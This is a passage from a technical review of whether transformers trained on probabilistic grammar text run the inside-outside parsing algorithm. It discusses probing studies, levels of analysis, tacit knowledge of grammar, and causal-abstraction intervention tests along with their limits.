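$$N_{\text{new}}=1+(v-1)\,\frac{m_3N-1}{v^3-1}$$

With two initial candidates and m₃ = 16, the formula gives about 1.42 candidates (a loss of about 0.35) when the network knows two levels of rules, and about 1.30 (a loss of about 0.26) when it knows all three. For mixed shapes, Parley checked the two-level value by running inside-outside with the true rules for the lower levels and uninformative averages above them, and got almost the same result.

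The agreement is strong evidence about what information the networks use at each stage, because a predictor that had memorised common sentences, or had learned the rules in no particular order, would not be expected to plateau at these losses. It is weaker evidence about how the networks compute their predictions. Each plateau value is the loss of the best predictor with a given amount of information, so any procedure that extracts the same information will plateau at the same loss.

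### Hidden symbols and the final prediction

Parley then checked whether the networks' states contain the symbols that each stage requires. At four checkpoints, one per stage, he trained linear probes on 32,768 sentences to predict three symbols: the parent of words 22 to 24, the parent of words 19 to 21, and the symbol above the first nine words. Each probe used the state at the last word of the phrase under its symbol.

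The symbols became readable in the expected order. At the second plateau, the probe could recover the parent of words 22 to 24 but not the parent of words 19 to 21, which became readable with the third stage. The symbol above the first nine words became readable with the last. Probing a finished network can't show this timing. When a symbol becomes readable at about the time the loss falls to the level that requires it, the network is more likely to be using it. The timing doesn't prove that it is, because the same change in the network could improve the prediction and make the symbol readable as a by-product.

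The probes' accuracy for the symbol above the first nine words levelled off at about the middle layer in both the 6-layer and the 12-layer network. To see what the later layers do, Parley trained another linear probe to predict the last word from the final position after each layer. Its loss kept falling through the second half of the network and reached the optimum only near the end. Early in training, when the network used only the last few words, the first few layers were enough. The final stage of training needed more layers than the stage before it.

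Parley interprets the middle layer as the boundary between an inside pass, which builds up the hidden symbols, and an outside pass, which uses them to refine the prediction. The profile was roughly the same for sentences of other lengths.

Networks trained only on all-ternary sentences had no such boundary. In a three-layer network, each layer added one level of the grammar directly to the prediction of the last word. The probe for that word reached the first plateau's loss after one layer, the loss for two levels of rules after two, and the optimal loss after three.

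Both kinds of network come close to the same optimal predictions on the test sentences but arrive at them differently, so near-optimal predictions on a set of sentences evidently don't determine how the computation is organised. However, the networks differed in training text and depth, and their predictions would diverge on sentences of other shapes.

On mixed text, three layers failed to reach the optimum, six reached it, and twelve did no better than six. Parley suspects four might be enough, although six made training better and more stable. If four are enough, the network can't be using three layers for an upward pass and three more for a downward pass, as the simplest version of his interpretation would suggest. It would have to overlap the two passes, or avoid the downward pass as the design of Garnier-Brun and colleagues does.

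### Probabilities or possibilities

Parley's grammar also makes it hard to tell inside-outside from simpler parsing. At f = 1/4, groups of words often look like phrases without being phrases, but the whole sentence almost always has only one possible tree shape. For the 27-word test sentences, the length alone determines the shape. The first plateau shows that the networks don't use this clue at the start, but they could learn to use it later.

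Once the shape is known, the probabilities are easy to compute. No two symbols share an expansion, so each last word that fits the sentence has exactly one derivation. These derivations are equally probable because all ternary rules are equally likely. The optimal prediction therefore assigns the same probability to every word that fits and zero to the rest.

A network can compute this prediction by recording only which symbols are possible over which spans, as a parser does when it decides whether a sentence is grammatical. This takes a chart of yes-or-no entries rather than inside and outside probabilities. A network that used such a chart would have the same final loss as one that computed the probabilities, and a probe for the true symbols would succeed equally well on both.

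Parley's probes can't separate the two cases because they test for the true symbol, not the probability of each alternative. His experiments support the claim that the networks recover hidden structure and resolve local ambiguity. His claim that they also carry out inside-outside computation rests on the order of events across layers, but other parsers would show the same order. Zhao and colleagues do probe for the relevant probabilities, but only at a single layer and with less convincing accuracy for long spans.

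### Evidence that networks use what they encode

None of these three bodies of work relies on interventions. Parley's probe for the last word comes closest, since it amounts to cutting off the later layers and training a new output layer. This shows where the information needed for the prediction becomes easy to read, but not that the hidden symbols produced the prediction.

*How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026) studies next-word prediction and reaches similar conclusions. The trained networks closely match the grammar's next-word probabilities, and probes recover information that classical parsing algorithms use. Early layers collect local patterns, and later layers combine them into a compact summary used for prediction. Zhou, Wang and Yang also construct a transformer that parses binary grammars with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of sentence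 length. They report that the trained networks' predictions and internal states closely resemble those of this transformer.

According to Parley, their experiments use trees of fixed shape. The number of levels in a balanced binary tree is the logarithm of the sequence length, so one layer per level would be enough, as in the networks of Garnier-Brun and colleagues. The resemblance to a construction is more specific evidence than a successful probe, because the construction predicts what each layer should contain. But the abstract bases its account on probing and that resemblance, and mentions no interventions.

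Intervention experiments on a simpler language show why the omission matters. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines networks trained on balanced brackets. A parser can predict a closing bracket by keeping a stack, a list of the brackets still open, and looking at the one on top. Probes recovered the depth of nesting, the distances in the hierarchy and the top of the stack. But these signals differed in their effects when the experimenters changed the networks' internal states and attention patterns, so the probes' success had not shown which signals the networks depended on.

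The table separates what each study found in the networks' states from its evidence that predictions depend on it.

| Study | Task and text | Encoded | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Masked words, English grammar | Tree shape and marginals of short spans; weak evidence for long spans | No direct evidence |
| Garnier-Brun and colleagues | Masked symbols, fixed trees | True ancestors, one level per layer | Indirect: predictions match exact inference even on unusual inputs |
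| Parley | Last word, varying trees | True hidden symbols | Indirect: symbols become readable as the loss falls |
| *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* | Next word, fixed trees | Information that parsing algorithms use | Indirect: predictions and states resemble a constructed parser |
| *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* | Balanced brackets | Depth, distance and top of the stack | Tested by intervention: the signals differ in their effects |

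## What would count as running the algorithm, and how to test it

Interventions can show which internal signals a network's predictions depend on. Concluding that the network runs the inside-outside algorithm also requires a standard for when two computations count as the same algorithm. Much of the disagreement between the three views comes from applying different standards.

### Levels of analysis

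In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr described information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level covers which function a system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. A cash register and a schoolchild both compute sums, but the register may work in binary and the child in decimal digits.

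Low loss is evidence about what Marr called the computational level, because it shows which function a network computes. The claim that the network runs inside-outside is about his algorithmic level. Marr's distinction doesn't settle when two procedures count as the same algorithm. On a strict reading, a change of basis produces a new algorithm, because it changes how the system represents every span.

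Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a more exact standard in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also run the same algorithm. Pylyshyn defined an algorithm relative to a system's functional architecture, meaning the operations it performs as single steps. For a transformer, the natural choice of single steps is the products and weighted sums inside a layer. Under that choice, inside-outside takes the same steps in any basis, and only the weights differ. Substitution, which runs an inside pass for every candidate word, takes different steps, so it is only weakly equivalent to inside-outside.

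Pylyshyn's main evidence for strong equivalence in human subjects was how the time they take on a task varies with the problem. This evidence is of little use for a transformer, which passes every sentence through the same number of layers. An experimenter can check at which layer a prediction settles, but that layer also depends on how many steps the network performs in parallel.

### Knowing the rules of a grammar

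Philosophers of language have faced a similar problem with human speakers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* explains that a speaker might know facts about particular sentences, such as that one of them is ambiguous, or might know the theory from which such facts follow, and could give the same answers either way.

Gareth Evans made the problem precise in 1981 with a language of 100 sentences, each consisting of one of ten names and one of ten predicates. One theory of its meaning lists all 100 sentences. Another has an entry for each of the 20 words and a rule for combining them. The theories agree about every sentence, so correct understanding can't show which one describes a speaker. Evans suggested looking at how the speaker's abilities hang together:

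- **Acquisition.** A speaker who works from the words can understand a new combination of familiar words without having to learn it separately.
- **Loss.** If this speaker forgets a name, all ten sentences containing it become unintelligible together.
- **Common cause.** A single internal state helps to explain the speaker's understanding of all ten.

On this approach, as Wright (1986) describes it, the entries of the theory describe the speaker's dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, and the speaker need not believe the entries themselves.

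In Martin Davies's 1987 account, as Heal (1994) summarises it in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, a person tacitly knows a theory if each of its propositions has a separate internal counterpart and the causal relations between the counterparts match the logical relations between the propositions. Changing one counterpart should then change every belief that depends on it, in a correlated way.

The same criterion can distinguish grammars that make identical predictions. Suppose an experimenter doubles the weight a system gives to one rule. In the three-word grammar, doubling S → Pa Ra doubles the weight of the four sentences that start with a, so the predicted probability of a rises from 0.8 to 0.89 in "? a a" and from 0.2 to 0.33 in "? b a". Predictions for the second and third words stay the same, because both candidates complete a sentence with the same first word. In the left-branching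 twin, doubling S → La Pa changes only predictions for the third word. In a stored list of twelve predictions, changing one entry affects no other entry.

This experiment requires a separate component for each rule, but training may spread a rule over many weights that are also used for other rules. Davies denied in 1990 that neural networks could meet his conditions. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that large language models can meet them, based on certain features of their architecture.

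Heal shows that Davies's criterion for having a tacit theory is easy to meet. She imagines someone who predicts how other people's hearts will behave by experimenting on a spare heart. The spare heart's size, layout and muscle strength each affect a whole class of predictions, much as the axioms of a theory would, so this person meets the criterion. The criterion likewise doesn't restrict how a network represents the rules of a grammar or how it combines them. A network that used substitution could meet it, since it has the same rules as one that runs inside-outside. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to intervene on the intermediate results.

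### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction formally defines when an algorithm describes a network's internal computation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) represents the algorithm as a graph of variables, each computed from earlier ones. A map τ translates the network's states into values of these variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the matching intervention in the network.

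The usual test is an interchange intervention. Let x be a base input and x′ a source input. The experimenter runs the network on x′, records the part of its state that supposedly represents a variable v, and writes it into the run on x. In the algorithm, v likewise takes the value it has for x′. The test succeeds if

$$f_N\big(x,\;h_v\leftarrow h_v(x')\big)=f_A\big(x,\;v\leftarrow v(x')\big)$$

where f_N and f_A are the outputs of the network and the algorithm, and h_v is the relevant part of the network's state.

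A network rarely stores a variable in a single dedicated neuron, so the experimenter uses an alignment map, an invertible function that expresses a layer's state in new coordinates. The experimenter replaces the coordinates assigned to v, applies the inverse map, and lets the network continue. The standard method, distributed alignment search, trains the map by gradient descent to make the network's altered outputs match the algorithm's. The score is the percentage of new interventions for which the network's most probable output matches the algorithm's output.

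### Overwriting a chart entry

For inside-outside, a natural variable to test is the inside vector of a phrase, which lists the inside probability of every symbol over the phrase's span. The experimenter overwrites the network's representation of this vector, leaves the words unchanged, and compares the network's new prediction with the one the outside recursion gives from the new vector.

In the three-word grammar's "? a a", Ra and Rb have inside probabilities 0.64 and 0.16 over the last two words. The outside probabilities at the gap are then 0.32 for Pa and 0.08 for Pb, so the optimal prediction gives "a" a probability of 0.8. Over "b a", the inside probabilities of Ra and Rb are 0.04 and 0.16. If the experimenter copies these two values from a run on "? b a" into the run on "? a a", the outside probabilities become 0.02 and 0.08. The predicted probability of "a" should then fall to 0.2,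 although the visible words are still "a a".

The expected effect depends on the grammar. If the root uses the original rules with probability θ and those of the left-branching twin otherwise, the same intervention changes the probability of a to

$$\frac{0.32-0.30\,\theta}{0.40-0.30\,\theta}$$

The intervention gives 0.2 for the original grammar, 0.68 for an equal mixture, and 0.8, which is no change, for the twin. These grammars have the same optimal predictor, so the intervention can reveal a difference that ordinary predictions can't. An experimenter who expects 0.2 and finds no change has not ruled out inside-outside, because the network may be running it with another grammar for the same text.

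For the mixture, the standard score would not show the effect, because the network's top choice is still a, even though its probability has fallen from 0.8 to 0.68. The experimenter should therefore compare probabilities, preferably as log-odds.

A positive result in this small grammar would still be ambiguous. Given the second word, the third adds no information about the first, so a network that stored only the second word would also change its prediction from 0.8 to 0.2. More generally, a network might copy a phrase's words to one place and work out their effect later. Exchanging the contents of that place would change the prediction just as exchanging inside vectors would.

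Writing in values that no phrase produces would be a stricter test. In the original grammar, every two-word phrase gives Ra and Rb inside probabilities in the ratio 4 to 1 or 1 to 4. If the experimenter sets the ratio to 2 to 1, the outside recursion predicts the word a with probability 2/3. There is no particular reason to expect this answer from a network that merely stores words. In longer sentences, overwriting one vector should also change the predictions at several gaps, each by the amount the recursion gives.

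The test could fail even if the network runs the algorithm. One construction by Zhao and colleagues stores every inside probability at both ends of its span, so overwriting one copy would leave the other intact. A network might also recompute the phrase from its words in a later layer. The experimenter has to change all copies before later steps use them, and a negative result is convincing only after a thorough search for other copies.

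### Which rival methods the test would separate

Overwriting the vector for a phrase that doesn't contain the gap can't distinguish inside-outside from backpropagation, which performs the same multiplications. It also can't detect a change of basis, because exchanging a whole vector doesn't require knowing which direction stands for which symbol. Computing the marginals top-down also gives the same result in this test, as does substitution if all candidate words share the altered entry.

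Intervening on a phrase that contains the gap can distinguish substitution from inside-outside. In "a ? a", inside-outside predicts the middle word without using Ra's inside probability over the last two words, so overwriting that probability should have no effect on the prediction. Substitution uses separate values for the completed phrases, 0.64 for "a a" and 0.04 for "b a", and swapping them would change the predicted probability of a from 16/17 to 1/17.

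The method that parses with holes responds differently from inside-outside when an inside probability is overwritten, even if the phrase doesn't contain the gap. Suppose a sentence has eight words and every phrase splits into its first word and the rest. This method cuts the tree at words 4 to 8, the smallest phrase that covers more than half of the words. It then uses the inside probability of that phrase and the weight of the rest of the tree, but never the inside probability of words 3 to 8, so overwriting that value would not affect the prediction of the first word. Overwriting it in inside-outside would affect the prediction, which depends on the value for words 2 to 8, because the inside recursion computes that value from the one for words 3 to 8.

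| Method | Overwriting a phrase without the gap | Overwriting a phrase with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inside-outside | Change given by the outside recursion | No change |
| Backpropagation | Same change | No change |
| Change of basis | Same change | No change |
| Top-down marginals | Same change | No change after normalising |
| Substitution | Same change, if candidates share the entry | Change, if the candidates' values differ |
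| Parsing with holes | Change only for phrases that the method reads | No change |
| Complete table | No entry to overwrite | No entry to overwrite |

Neither intervention shows how the network obtained an inside vector. A network that had memorised the vectors of all short phrases would respond just like one that computed them. The experimenter could distinguish the two by overwriting the vector of a smaller phrase and seeing whether the vector of the phrase around it changes as the inside recursion requires. The larger phrase's vector would stay the same if the network had looked it up directly.

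### Many explanations for one network

More than one algorithm may pass such tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough to list all their possible explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour when everything else is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates whose values fit the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

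They also started with an algorithm and searched for it in the network. They tested two of 56 logical formulas for XOR by hand. Both formulas passed every interchange intervention, and together the two formulas matched the network in 159 different ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match between an algorithm and their neurons.

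XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs and a yes-or-no output. A masked-word predictor has to return correct probabilities for many words in many contexts, so fewer alternative explanations can fit its behavior. Consistent with this, Méloux and colleagues found that training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations for each. But nobody can enumerate the explanations of a full-sized transformer, so it isn't clear how far the number would fall. Méloux and colleagues place the burden of proof on those who expect the problem to disappear in larger networks.

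### Alignment maps without limits

Sutter and colleagues prove a more general result about the alignment map. If the map can be any invertible function, then every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, for interventions with values taken from real inputs. The theorem makes four further assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite sentences is.
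- Every layer's state differs for different inputs.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

The proof relies on the map being unrestricted. Each state identifies its input, so the map can compute the value that any algorithm would assign to a variable and place it in the chosen coordinates. After the intervention, the map can send the altered coordinates to a state that produces the required output. The map then performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

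A network that used the additive shortcut could therefore appear to run inside-outside. The theorem concerns only the most probable output, so matching exact probabilities would require stronger assumptions about which outputs each layer can produce. But a flexible map could supply much of the computation in that case too.

Sutter and colleagues observed this problem in experiments. They tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on naming the recipient in sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other. With a flexible map, the proposed algorithm matched even untrained models perfectly. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the algorithm still matched them after training, with lower accuracy. In the largest model, the match under linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely, and became nearly perfect only once training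 was complete.

### Comparing networks through their implementations

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) suggest comparing two networks without first describing what either does. They define an interpretation as an algorithm at a chosen level of detail, and its implementations as all the networks it describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

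To estimate this, they make variants of each network by altering components that don't contribute to its behaviour on the task. They then measure how well a linear transformation can map one network's states to another's. If two networks share an interpretation, each should resemble the other's variants about as closely as its own. Their score, congruity, is close to 1 in that case, and close to 0 if each network consistently resembles its own variants more than the other's.

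They tested the method on a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four algorithms sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting or comparing. For each algorithm, they produced 100 transformers of different sizes, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and one of the other two.

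The same approach could work for inside-outside. An experimenter could build separate transformers to run inside-outside, substitution, and parsing with holes on the same grammar, produce many variants of each, and see which group a trained network resembles most. This would be a fairer test than comparing the network with inside-outside alone. It would still depend on linear similarity, and could only rank the methods the experimenter included.

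Sun and Toneva also prove that the level of detail has to be fixed in advance. Any two networks with the same outputs share a trivial interpretation with a single step from input to output. A third network can also run both in parallel and average their answers, so that each of the two describes part of it. Unless the level of detail is fixed, two networks count as equivalent whenever they compute the same function. So saying that a network runs "the same algorithm" as inside-outside has no useful meaning until someone specifies which intermediate results must match.

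### Restricting the map

One response to these results is to allow only simple alignment maps, usually linear ones. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to believe a network encodes the relevant quantities linearly, but they know of no principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy.

Inside vectors are a favourable case. The constructions of Zhao and colleagues store them linearly, and a change of basis keeps them linear. A network might instead store logarithms of the probabilities, as parsing programs often do to avoid very small numbers. A linear map could still find the coordinates that hold the logarithms and exchange them as a group. The experimenter would need to know that the network uses logarithms only when writing in new values.

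If a linear map passed the chart-entry test, we could claim at most that the network's predictions depend on linearly encoded inside vectors in the way the outside recursion requires. Failure would show only that the map didn't recover such vectors. The network might lack them or encode them in another way.

### Demanding generalisation

Another reply is to fit the map on some inputs and test it on others. Ordinary held-out examples are not enough, because the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues succeeded on those even in untrained networks. But the flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences, apparently because it had learned about particular names rather than a general variable.

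Demanding tests of this kind are easy to design with PCFG text. An experimenter could fit the map on phrases built from one set of rules and test it on phrases built from another, or fit it on short sentences and test it on longer ones. Phrases with the same inside vector but no words in common would be particularly useful, because they should be interchangeable in any context, including contexts not used to fit the map.

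Success would support the claim that, under intervention, the network's predictions respond to changes in inside vectors as inside-outside requires, across the phrases and contexts tested. This would make it very unlikely that the network relies on a memorised list of cases. It would not rule out backpropagation, top-down computation of marginals or a change of basis, because these would produce the same responses in every context.

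### Settling for a class of algorithms

A third reply is to look for a class of algorithms instead of a single one. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* describes theories of linguistic or other competence as specifying a class of algorithms that share important properties. Such a theory is more specific than a description of the function alone, but it leaves open which algorithm in the class a system runs.

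Méloux and colleagues discuss the similar, pragmatic view that if an explanation lets people predict and control a network, it may not matter that other explanations do so equally well. They compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

For inside-outside, a useful class would contain every method that meets three conditions: it has an inside vector for each phrase, it computes that vector from those of smaller phrases using the grammar's rules, and its predictions depend on the vector as the outside recursion requires. This class includes inside-outside, backpropagation, the top-down computation of marginals and changes of basis. It also includes substitution, but only for phrases that don't contain the gap. It excludes parsing with holes, the additive shortcut and the complete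 table.

An experimenter could test all three conditions by overwriting the vectors of both smaller and larger phrases. If a network passed for phrases of every length, we could claim at most that it runs a chart-based dynamic program of the inside-outside family. This claim is weaker than saying that the network runs Baker's algorithm, because a network could pass without storing a separate outside probability for every phrase. It is much stronger than saying that the network predicts optimally, or that a probe can read span marginals from its states.
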